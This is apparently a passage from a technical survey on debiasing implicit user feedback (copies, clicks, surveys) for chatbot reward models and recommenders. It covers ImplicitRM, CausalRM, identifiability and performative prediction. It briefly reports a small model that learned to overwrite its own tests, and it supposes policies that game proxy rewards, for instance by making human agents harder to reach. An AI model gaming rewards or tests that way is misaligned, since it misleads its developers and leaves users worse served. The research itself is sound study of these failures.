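Doubly robust estimation protects against a wrong propensity by adding a second model, which predicts approval. It suits ratings, where the log shows who responded. Let T be 1 if a user rated the response, ê the estimated chance of a rating and q the predicted approval. The estimate for each response is

q + (T / ê) × (Y* − q)

The second term uses the observed ratings to correct the prediction. Suppose true approval is 90% and 2% of users leave a rating, whether or not they approve. If the prediction is incorrectly 60% but ê is correct, the average estimate is 0.60 + (0.02 / 0.02) × 0.30 = 0.90. If the prediction is correct but ê is incorrectly 5%, the correction averages zero and the average estimate is still 0.90. If both are wrong, the average estimate is 0.60 + (0.02 / 0.05) × 0.30 = 0.72.

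A log of copies doesn't show T. If the developer treats every missing copy as a rating of 0, then T and ê are both 1 for every response, and the estimate is just the copy rate.

Positive-unlabelled learning deals with data in which some cases are known positives and the rest could be positive or negative. In medical records, for example, a recorded diabetes diagnosis usually means that the patient has diabetes, but many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. Records of what users copy fit this description if users copy only what they approve of.

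Most of these methods assume that every positive case has the same chance c of being labeled. Approval is then the copy rate divided by c. In the example, users copied 318 of the 1,500 responses they approved of, so c is 21%. Dividing by c gives estimated approval rates of 142% for factual answers and 8.5% for conversational replies. A single constant can correct the overall total, but the estimate for factual answers is still about seventeen times the estimate for conversational replies.

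Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, point out that the assumption of a constant propensity also fails in medicine, since doctors screen older people more often for some diseases. Letting the propensity vary from case to case is more realistic, but the method then has to estimate two unknown functions from one column of data.

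### How ImplicitRM divides up the uncopied responses

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the equation Y = Y* × T for chatbot logs, also built ImplicitRM, a method for estimating both functions. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. One small neural network uses that list to estimate approval (p̂), and another uses it to estimate readiness to act (ê).

Every copied response belongs to the group in which the user approved and was ready to act. ImplicitRM splits each uncopied response among the other three groups, in proportion to how likely each one is. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the shares are:

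- disapproved and ready to act: (1 − p̂)ê / (1 − p̂ê)
- approved and not ready: p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê)
- disapproved and not ready: (1 − p̂)(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê)

With the correct estimates for the two kinds of response, an uncopied response divides as follows.

| Uncopied response | Disapproved, ready | Approved, not ready | Disapproved, not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer (p̂ = 0.60, ê = 0.50) | 29% | 43% | 29% |
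| Conversational reply (p̂ = 0.90, ê = 0.02) | 0.2% | 90% | 10% |

The approval network therefore counts each uncopied factual answer as 0.43 of an approval and each uncopied conversational reply as 0.90. If users copy 300 of a thousand factual answers, the estimated total is 300 + 0.43 × 700, or about 600 approvals.

The networks start without the correct estimates, so training alternates between two steps:

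1. Use the current p̂ and ê to calculate the group shares for a batch of responses.
2. Hold those shares fixed and adjust both networks to fit them. The approval network learns from the total share of the two "approved" groups, and the readiness network learns from the total share of the two "ready" groups.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute from every user's true approval. The proof requires the estimated group shares to equal the true probabilities, but those probabilities depend on approval, which the method is meant to estimate. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the correct shares if it starts from wrong ones.

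### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues had no records of real users copying responses, so they simulated them. They turned the ratings in three public datasets of responses into approve-or-disapprove labels, then simulated which responses users copied, assuming that users copy only responses they approve of. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

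| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no copy means disapproval) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three, beating the naive method by a large margin and the best alternative by 0.03 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues say weighting and doubly robust estimation did poorly because adapting them meant counting uncopied responses as disapproved.

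The correction mattered most when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they approved of, and about 0.10 when they copied 90%. Real actions can be much rarer than in either case, as hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

The simulation left out the problem that ImplicitRM was designed to solve. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers first marked every approved response as copied, then hid marks at random until a chosen share remained. An approved factual answer and an approved conversational reply would therefore have been equally likely to stay marked. The experiments show that ImplicitRM can handle missing copies, but they don't test whether it can distinguish a well-liked response that people rarely copy from a poor one.

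This also affects how to read the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time. Wang and colleagues froze the readiness network in one ablation and removed the "approved, not ready" group in another. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.68 in one and to 0.65 in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which result belongs to which ablation. They take the effect of freezing as evidence that propensity varies between responses. If they hid the copies at random, a likelier explanation is that the frozen network was stuck at the wrong overall level.

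The other ablation removes the "approved, not ready" group, so every uncopied response counts as a disapproval and the approval network has exactly the same loss as the naive method. Yet the naive method scored 0.55, at least 0.09 lower than this ablation. Differences in tuning may therefore account for some of ImplicitRM's lead.

Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train two chatbots on PKU-SafeRLHF with reinforcement learning. A separate language model scored the chatbots' answers on three safety tests, giving safer answers higher scores.

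| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), naive | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3 (4B), naive | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 (4B), ImplicitRM | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.897 |

A more accurate reward model clearly produced a safer policy here. But "approval" in this dataset means a low harm rating, and the simulated users copied only harmless responses. A real user who asks for help with malware is more likely to copy the answer that provides it.

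### Allowing for mistaken feedback

ImplicitRM cannot handle misclicks or other copies that don't reflect approval. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a related method by some of the same researchers, allows for such errors. It models how mistaken feedback arises and adjusts the loss for it, then weights each example by the inverse of its propensity.

The simplest correction for mistakes shows what a developer would need to know. If approving users copy with probability e₁ and dissatisfied users with probability e₀, then

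approval = (copy rate − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀)

If users copy 3% of responses overall and satisfied users copy 5%, approval is 60% if dissatisfied users never copy, but 50% if they copy 1% of the time. The closer the copy rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users are, the more sensitive the estimate is to small errors. Accounting for copying by dissatisfied users avoids the doubtful assumption that they never copy, but requires estimating how often they do.

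CausalRM also addresses users' tendency to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. It defines propensity as the chance that a user gives feedback on a given response. A single propensity for each response may not be enough to correct the bias when approving and disapproving users vote at different rates. Suppose 60% of users approve of an answer, 2% of them upvote it, and 4% of the others downvote it. Upvotes then make up 43% of the votes, and giving every vote on that answer the same weight doesn't change this share.

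Wang, Pan and colleagues report that CausalRM improved results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. ImplicitRM's largest improvements on the same tests were 15.3% and 10.5%. These percentages depend on how badly each baseline did, so they don't show that CausalRM is the better method.

### Why logs alone cannot separate approval from propensity

Even with unlimited data, a log of copies determines only the product p(x)e(x). Multiplying p by any function of the response and dividing e by the same function leaves the product unchanged, so the new pair fits the log equally well as long as both stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and Furmańczyk and colleagues describe recovering the two factors as "clearly impossible in general".

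For the conversational replies, which users copied 1.8% of the time, all of these explanations fit:

| Approval | Propensity | Copy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 45% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |

The log rules out only approval below 1.8%. The last row is the naive method's estimate. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, warn that an algorithm can settle on this solution because it explains the data perfectly. To avoid this, they lower their algorithm's propensity estimates slightly in every round.

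The third row swaps the two correct values. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' outcomes from incomplete follow-up, notes that even swapping the two models entirely does not change the fit.

ImplicitRM has the same weakness. Suppose it starts with the swapped values for conversational replies, an approval of 2% and a propensity of 90%. It then assigns 0.2% of each uncopied reply to the "approved, not ready" group. Adding the 18 copies gives 18 + 0.002 × 982, or about 20 approvals per thousand, the same 2% it started with. Any other pair of values with the right product also stays unchanged. The loss also doesn't determine which network represents approval, because the formulas treat the two networks alike.

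The result depends on the networks' initial weights and on which patterns the networks learn most easily. The high R² scores show that training can end near the right answer when propensity is constant. With real users, a developer could not tell from the log whether training had ended there.

### Assumptions that would settle it

One option is to assume that propensity depends on only a few known features. For example, a developer might assume that users' readiness to copy a chatbot's answer depends on the type of request, such as code or small talk, and not on the answer's wording. Differences in copying between two answers to the same type of request would then reflect differences in approval. This assumption fails if users copy numbered lists more readily than paragraphs they approve of equally.

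Restricting the features is also not enough. The same copy rates would still fit if the developer doubled the estimated approval of every conversational reply and halved their shared propensity, as long as no approval exceeded 100%. To rule this out, Bekker and Davis also assume "local certainty", which here means that each type of request has some answers that every user approves of. The copy rate of those answers then equals the propensity. If the best factual answers satisfy only 80% of users, their copy rate is 40%, although the propensity is 50%. The method then divides the average copy rate of factual answers, 30%, by 40% and estimates their average approval as 75%, when it is really 60%.

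Another option is to assume a mathematical form for approval and propensity. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if each follows a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities), the log determines both curves but not which one is approval and which is propensity. The developer would still have to decide that, perhaps by checking which curve rises with accuracy and which with formatting. The result also requires real behaviour to follow logistic curves, whereas large neural networks are popular partly because they can fit almost any shape.

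*Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, 2022) shows that a developer can either make strong assumptions about the data and let the propensity take any form, or assume a form for the propensity and rely on weaker assumptions about the data.

A developer who only wants to rank responses can use the copy rate if users more readily copy the responses they like more. The ranking will then be correct even though the copy rate is a poor measure of the level of approval. The method in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* is similarly designed to produce a score that puts cases in the right order without giving their probabilities. But in the running example, users like the conversational replies more and copy them less, so ranking by copy rate gives the wrong order.

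Developers can also collect different data instead of making stronger assumptions. Search engines have a similar problem, because people click on a result partly for its relevance and partly for its position on the page. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) proves that click data can reveal relative relevance only if the positions are sufficiently linked by results that appear in several of them. If links are missing, the search engine can create them by moving results between positions.

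A chatbot developer could randomly show users the same answer either as a paragraph or as a block with a copy button. If 2% of users copy the paragraph and 6% copy the block, the block has three times the propensity, provided that users approve of both equally. They may not, because changing an answer's format may make it easier to read. Search engines can rely on a similar condition more safely, because moving a web page up the list doesn't change the page.

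Asking users directly avoids this problem. Bekker and Davis mention labelling a small random sample as one way to find the overall share of positives. If 100 randomly chosen users rated each of the two kinds of response, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for factual answers and 6 for conversational replies. That is precise enough to correct the seventeenfold error, but learning how propensity varies within each kind would take many more ratings.

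### Subtracting the pull of a title

Wang, Feng and colleagues studied misleading titles on TikTok and a Norwegian news site. They estimated how much of each item's predicted clicks came from the title or cover alone and subtracted that part, rather than estimating the item's propensity.

Their model gives each item two scores for a given user. The item score, m, uses all of its features, and the title score, t, uses only what the user sees before clicking and lies between 0 and 1. The model multiplies them to predict clicks, and it learns both from the click log. To make recommendations, it imagines an item with the same title but otherwise average for that user, with an item score of c, and subtracts the prediction for that item:

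final score = m × t − c × t = (m − c) × t

Suppose the average item score is 1.0. A video with a misleading cover has an item score of 1.2 and a title score of 0.9, and one with an accurate cover has an item score of 1.6 and a title score of 0.6.

| Video | Predicted clicks (m × t) | Subtracted (c × t) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cover | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Honest cover | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

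The honest video now ranks first, even though the misleading one is predicted to get more clicks. The formula doesn't completely remove the title's influence, because an attractive title still raises the score of any item that is better than average.

The table gives a standard ranking score for the top 20 recommendations, counting only clicks that ended in likes as successes.

| Method | TikTok | News site |
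|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 0.0430 | 0.1059 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0406 | 0.0883 |
| Separate title score, no subtraction | 0.0461 | 0.1122 |
| Separate title score, with subtraction | 0.0476 | 0.1133 |

The full method improved on ordinary training by 11% on TikTok and 7% on the news site without using any likes in training. Most of the gain came from giving the title its own score during training. The subtraction added about a third of the gain on TikTok and a seventh on the news site. The results also depend heavily on how the model combines the scores. On the news site, adding them gave 0.0780, well below ordinary training.

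Inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction. The version tested adjusted for how likely users were to see an item, which doesn't correct for misleading titles. Wang, Feng and colleagues add that accurate propensities are hard to estimate when the features behind a bias are complex and changeable.

In a further test, researchers gave real items new titles and covers taken from items that people often clicked on but seldom liked. Their method usually pushed these fakes further below the originals than ordinary training did. This is good evidence that the method can detect a mismatch between title and content, but weaker evidence that it measures approval, because it learns only from clicks. A high item score may mean only that the item resembles others the user has clicked on.

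The method also requires knowing which features are the bait. This is harder with a chatbot's answer, which is a single piece of text, than on a video site, where the caption and the video are separate files. Some bait is still easy to isolate. For example, a developer could delete a goodbye or a closing teaser, score the answer again, and subtract the difference.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a method intended to make this separation inside the reward model. The method is also called CausalRM but is unrelated to the one above. It made the reward model less sensitive to length and flattering phrases, and more sensitive to changes in the final answer to a maths problem. It assumes that the features that should affect the reward can be separated from those that shouldn't. This is easier to accept in maths, where the final answer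 is written in its own box.

The effect of the copyable style is much harder to separate into helpful and unhelpful parts. Dropping an answer's caveats changes both its style and its substance. Users may copy a neat code block because it looks ready to use or because it actually saves them time. Subtracting the block's whole effect would penalise a useful improvement, but to subtract only the unhelpful part, the developer would already need to know how much users approved of the block.

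## Do the corrections survive when the policy changes the propensity?

A developer who corrects for propensity estimates it from the logs of an earlier policy, then uses the corrected reward to train a new one. If training changes how readily users act, the old propensities are wrong for the new outputs. Suppose a share p_new of users approve of the new outputs and copy them with propensity e_new, but the developer still divides by the old propensity, e_old. The corrected estimate of approval is then

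p_new × e_new / e_old

The estimate is off by the same factor as the change in propensity. In the copyable-style example, the copy rate was 3.99% and the old propensity was 5%, so the correction gives an estimated approval rate of 0.0399 / 0.05 ≈ 80%, although only 57% of users approve.

| Policy | True approval | Copy rate | Approval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 3.00% | 60% |
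| Better answers | 66% | 3.30% | 66% |
| More copyable style | 57% | 3.99% | 80% |

The correction is exact for the two policies that didn't change the propensity, but it fails for the one that raised it. Dividing every copy rate by 0.05 also leaves the order and ratios of the rates unchanged, so training favours the copyable style as strongly as it would without any correction. The developer would notice an estimate above 100%, but the estimate would get that high only if the propensity exceeded 8.8%.

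### Three reasons a propensity estimate goes wrong

A developer would normally predict the propensity from features of the prompt and response instead of storing a single number. Whether new data fixes the prediction depends on what has changed.

Users may respond by the same rule as before while the policy writes outputs that were rare in the logs. If only 1% of the old responses were in the copyable style, the propensity model was trained on few examples of it and may assign them the same propensity as other answers. Fresh data supplies more examples. If the developer also measures approval, such as with a survey, the model can learn the right propensity for the new style.

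Fresh data helps less if the propensity model leaves out the feature that the policy changes. Suppose a developer estimates one propensity for each type of request and ignores the format of the answer. Half of the new outputs are the better answers and half are in the copyable style, and a large survey shows that users approve of 61.5% of them. The average propensity is then 5.9%. Dividing by it gives an estimated approval of 56% for the better answers and 67% for the copyable ones, when the true figures are 66% and 57%. The average is still right, but the copyable answers now rank above the better ones, and training depends on the ranking. The developer has to add the format to the propensity model as well as collect new data.

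Users may also change. Someone who learns that a chatbot's code blocks paste cleanly may start copying more answers of every kind, and someone who has read the same cheerful goodbye fifty times may stop leaving hearts. The propensity then depends on what users have seen over several months as well as on the current response. Fresh data with a survey gives the right figure for today's users, but that figure goes out of date as their habits change. To detect this, a developer can randomly assign users to the new policy or the old one, give them time to get used to it, and then show both groups the same set of old outputs. If the groups copy those outputs at different rates, the users have changed.

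### Why fresh logs are not enough

Fresh data cannot fully correct the estimate in any of these situations without a survey. On-policy training like Cursor's keeps the log up to date, but the log still records only the product of approval and propensity, so a rise in copying from 3% to 3.99% could come from either.

On-policy data prevents one kind of error. A reward model trained on old logs may wrongly predict that users will copy some strange new output, and fresh logs will show that they don't. This check doesn't eliminate the copyable style, because users do copy it more.

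ImplicitRM, which estimates approval and propensity together, would not necessarily make the full error in the table, because it can revise the propensity too. Consider an idealised version with one kind of response. Starting from the old estimates of 60% approval and 5% propensity, and run on the new copy rate, its two steps settle at about 61% and 6.6%. The method adds the extra copies to both totals, but the propensity total is much smaller, so it grows by a larger proportion. The 61% estimate is much closer to true approval than 80% is, but it has risen by a point while true approval has fallen by three. As before, other starting values would give a different answer.

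### What happens to click models when the ranking changes

Research on search engines provides the best evidence on how well such corrections work under a new policy. Researchers use click models to try to separate a result's relevance from other causes of clicks, chiefly its position on the page. They usually test a click model on data from the same ranking policy that produced its training data.

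In *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2023) tested how well click models work when the ranking policy changes. They trained the models on clicks from simulated users who saw the most relevant documents near the top, then tested them on the same documents in reverse order. The table gives each model's agreement with human relevance ratings, where 1 is perfect, and its perplexity, which measures error in predicting clicks. Perplexity is 1 for perfect predictions and 2 for a model that always predicts a 50% chance of a click.

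| Click model | Agreement with relevance ratings | Perplexity, original ranking | Perplexity, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document's average click rate, ignoring position | 0.92 | 1.343 | 1.468 |
| Neural click model | 0.79 | 1.325 | 1.350 |
| User browsing model | 0.86 | 1.327 | 1.341 |
| Model with the same structure as the simulated users | 0.78 | 1.323 | 1.336 |
| The simulated users' exact behaviour | 1.00 | 1.286 | 1.300 |

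The last row shows that clicks on the reversed ranking were slightly harder to predict even with perfect knowledge. Of the four trained models, the one that ignored position agreed best with the relevance ratings, yet its predictions became far worse when the order changed. It had given high scores to documents that got many clicks for being at the top, and because the original ranking was good, those documents were also relevant. The neural model predicted clicks slightly better than the user browsing model before the change and worse after it.

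Deffayet and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real logs from the Korean search engine Naver. A crude score based on how often and how high the search engine had shown each document agreed with human ratings better than any of the click models did. A chatbot developer could be misled in the same way. If the old policy's most copyable answers were also its best ones, a reward model that had learned only copyability would pass a test on the old logs. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023), proposes a separate test of whether a click model has removed the bias.

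Choosing a policy by a click model's predictions is a harder test of the model than predicting clicks, and closer to what reinforcement learning does. Deffayet and colleagues had each model score 40,320 orderings of ten results and chose the one with the most predicted clicks. With the simpler models, the chosen ordering reliably drew more clicks from simulated users than sorting by estimated relevance did. With the two most flexible models, it sometimes drew only as many clicks, or fewer, although one of these models had been among the most reliable at predicting clicks under a changed ranking. Searching thousands of options tends to find the one whose value the model overestimates most, which is called the optimiser's curse. A flexible model of approval and propensity could fail the same way when a policy trains against it.

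### When the correction lacks a feature that the policy uses

Many companies use a "two-tower" click model, in which one part scores relevance and another scores the effect of position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. Earlier studies found that these models became worse at ranking as the search engine that collected the clicks improved.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that the logging policy makes no difference if the model can represent users' true behaviour and the data is varied enough to separate relevance from position. If the model makes systematic errors that are related to where the policy places documents, the policy can make the bias worse.

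One test of this used a million simulated search sessions built on data from Bing. The logging policy ranked documents using 136 features, while the two-tower model received only 100 of them. The model misjudged the effect of position, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. A propensity model that ignores format has the same weakness if the chatbot's policy uses particular formats for particular requests.

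Hager and colleagues then gave more weight to documents in positions where the policy rarely placed them. This removed the extra bias caused by the policy, as long as the ranking was partly random. It did nothing when every document always appeared in the same position, and it never removed the error caused by the missing features. Adding features can also make it harder to separate relevance from position, because this requires close matches between documents in different positions, and documents described in more detail have fewer of them. A chatbot developer who adds dozens of style features would similarly need many answers of similar quality written in different styles.

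### What happened on Baidu's real clicks

Simulated users follow whatever rule the researchers choose, so tests on real users matter more. The Chinese search engine Baidu released records of 1.2 billion searches, along with expert ratings of how relevant documents were to about 7,000 queries. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses part of this data to compare standard corrections for position with training on raw clicks.

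The corrections improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as the experts judged them. The table shows results for language models trained from scratch on the clicks, some to predict each click separately and others on whole pages of results. A higher ranking score is better, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| Training | Correction | Ranking score | Error in predicting clicks |
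|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clicks | None | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Separate clicks | Two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Separate clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Whole pages | None | 8.48 | – |
| Whole pages | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Whole pages | Dual learning (estimates both factors) | 7.80 | – |

Inverse propensity weighting lowered the ranking score in both kinds of training, and in one of them the ranking was worse than a random order. The best model used no correction. In a separate comparison using smaller models, BM25, a simple keyword-matching formula, ranked documents better than every model trained on clicks.

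RegressionEM, one of the corrections tested on the smaller models, counts each unclicked result as partly relevant, using the same formula that ImplicitRM uses to count an uncopied chatbot response as partly approved. It was the only correction for separate clicks that improved the smaller models' rankings, and the gains were small and not always statistically significant. Its task was also easier than ImplicitRM's, because it assumed that position alone determined whether users looked at a result, and some documents appeared in several positions.

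These results do not prove that the corrections estimate users' preferences wrongly. Experts may value different documents from the people who typed the queries. The models also learned from the ten results that users saw, while the experts rated documents drawn from the top thousand. Hager and colleagues suspect that both differences contributed, along with the strength of Baidu's existing ranking. They think it unlikely that the data lacked a position effect or that the methods failed to find it, because four ways of estimating it gave similar answers. So correcting for a real bias can improve click predictions without improving the ranking on an independent measure of quality.

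In one respect, search is an easier setting than chat, because a ranking policy can't rewrite a page to make people click on it. The simulated searchers also followed fixed rules, so those experiments don't test the effects of habit or fatigue.

### How retraining can settle at a poor policy

Developers usually deal with outdated data by retraining, and the policy may stop changing after several rounds. This need not be a good sign, because predictions can influence the outcomes they predict, as research on performative prediction shows. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely.

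A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all possible models when each is judged on the data it would produce.

A simplified version of their coin-toss example shows the difference. A model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction affects the coin, so the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Each round of retraining sets θ to match the latest data. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities are both 75%. But setting θ to 0.33 would give a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. The model would then predict 83%, which would raise the true probability to 77%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining never reaches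 this value because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new prediction will change the coin.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes two ways for a model to reduce its error. Learning means fitting people's current behaviour, and steering means changing that behaviour so that the model predicts it better. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there gives no reason to doubt the model, even if another model would do better.

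The copyable style can become an echo chamber of this kind. Suppose the developer again uses one propensity for all answers and updates it with a survey after every round. Training moves the policy towards the copyable style until nearly every answer uses it. The survey then gives an average propensity of 7% and a corrected approval of 0.0399 / 0.07 = 57%, both of which are correct. If the policy occasionally writes one of the better answers, its corrected approval is 0.033 / 0.07 = 47%. Its true approval is 66%, but because the estimate is lower than the copyable style's, the next round of training steers the policy away from it. The policy has stopped changing and the developer's average estimate is accurate, but users were more satisfied with the original baseline.

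Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), it must vary smoothly with the data, and the data must change only a little when the model does. Specifically, the sensitivity of the data to the model must be below γ/β, where γ measures how curved the bowl is and β measures how sharply the loss responds to the data. If any condition fails, convergence is not guaranteed, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not cover chatbots.

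Even where the theorem applies, the stable point may be bad. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data responds weakly enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point has the highest error of any model once the sensitivity exceeds γ/(2β), and retraining still converges to it as long as the sensitivity is below γ/β. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that finds stable points with exponentially fewer deployments and without assuming that the data changes smoothly with the model. That would save a developer time, but it doesn't make the stable point better for users.

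The theory is limited here because it is about prediction error, and a model could predict copies perfectly while users approved of very little. The basic version also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, which rules out habit and fatigue. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that researchers have proposed many extensions to it.

### The assumption in interaction-grounded learning

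*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) studies how a system can learn from feedback whose meaning nobody has specified. The system receives a situation, chooses from a fixed list of actions, and observes feedback. A hidden reward of 0 or 1 records whether the action was right, and the system has to work out from the feedback alone which actions earn the reward. For a chatbot, the situation would be the prompt, the action the answer, the hidden reward the user's approval, and the feedback whatever the user did next.

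*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) points out, citing an earlier proof, that this is possible only with some assumption that links feedback to reward. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) states the original assumption that feedback is independent of the situation and the action once the reward is known. Under this assumption, the policy's action can affect what users do only by affecting whether they approve.

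Suppose approving users copied every answer with the same probability, e₁, and dissatisfied users copied every answer with the same probability, e₀. If e₁ were larger than e₀, a policy could raise its copy rate only by earning more approval. A propensity shift breaks this assumption, because approving users copy 5% of answers in one style and 7% in another.

Later versions relax the assumption. The personalised method lets feedback depend on the user, so it can handle one person who copies everything and another who copies nothing. It still assumes that, for a given user opinion of the content, the content itself doesn't affect the feedback. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets feedback depend on the action but not on the situation. A numbered list could then have a higher propensity than a paragraph, as long as the difference was the same for every request.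 But people probably copy a list of commands more readily than a list of consoling thoughts, and a chatbot can write far more answers than a fixed list of actions could hold.

The earlier versions also assume that rewards are rare under a known starting policy, which is a poor fit for a chatbot that already satisfies 60% of its users.

Hu and colleagues built a method that enforces the original independence assumption while it learns to infer the reward. It outperformed an existing method in several experiments. But enforcing the assumption on the inferred reward does not make it true of real users. When the only feedback is a yes-or-no signal such as copying, the naive method of treating each copy as approval already satisfies the assumption perfectly, because once the inferred reward is known, the answer adds no information about whether the user copied it. Richer feedback, such as a written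 reply, gives the method more information from which to infer the reward.

### Has anyone tested this on a language model?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model against a debiased reward and then measured whether the propensity shifted. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues trained two chatbots against ImplicitRM's reward and found that the chatbots' answers became safer.

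That test could not have revealed a propensity shift, because writing style had no effect on copying in the simulation, and no real or simulated user reacted to the trained chatbots' answers. Training also lasted only 20 steps, to avoid overfitting. The small Qwen model that learned to overwrite its own tests took about 100 steps, and a subtler habit might take longer to appear.

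## Which changes to the reward or the training help?

Correcting old logs doesn't stop a policy from changing how readily users act. Developers can instead change what they reward the policy for, or limit how much training can change it. Recommender companies have tested some of these changes on live users, but there are few published tests on language models.

### Approval surveys in the reward

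The most direct change is to ask users whether a response served them well and base the reward on their answers. If the developer asks about a random 1% of responses, the policy can't make the question more likely to appear by using a copyable format or a well-timed goodbye. The timing also has to be random, because if the question always came at the end of a conversation, training would reinforce only good endings.

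Few users answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one on the short-video platform Kuaishou. It appears on only about 0.5% of video views, because it interrupts people, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a policy would have to give more than 42 million responses to collect the roughly 4,200 answers needed to detect a fall in approval from 60% to 57%.

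Companies train a second model to predict survey answers and use its predictions where they have no answers. In Kuaishou's seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% in one part of the service. In another part, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% and dissatisfied answers fell by 1.1%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects from asking users how well a video matched their interests. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

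These results suggest that a company can use surveys without losing engagement. But both systems choose among existing videos, while a chatbot can write text unlike anything in the survey data. Meta's survey model is also right only 63% of the time when it predicts that a video matches a user's interests, up from 48% for the rules it replaced.

A policy can exploit a survey model that relies on user actions. Suppose the model learns from the baseline chatbot that all users who copy an answer approve of it, and 58.8% of those who don't copy it also approve. When the copyable style raises copying from 3% to 3.99%, the model's estimate of approval rises from 60% to 60.4%, although true approval has fallen to 57%. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asked users whether it had solved their problem. Most didn't reply, and training on predicted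 answers worked better than training on the raw ones. But the developers advise against basing the predictions on whether the user went on to a human agent, because that is a result of a bad experience. A policy could get better predicted answers by making human agents harder to reach.

For language models, the closest work so far is about predicting user satisfaction from behaviour. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) pairs real users' behaviour with their satisfaction scores for AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show with their results. A model that predicts these scores well could still fail when used as the reward for training a policy.

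### Who answers the survey

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that satisfied users of a large Google recommender were more likely to answer surveys, which only about 2% of users did. They trained a model to predict who would answer and gave more weight to answers from people who seldom do. Survey answers are easier to weight than copies, because the log shows who saw the survey and ignored it. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences fell, most of all among users with low response rates.

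The weighting corrects for differences between kinds of users and items, but not for satisfied users being more likely to respond than dissatisfied users of the same kind. The weighting of votes on a chatbot's answers has the same limitation.

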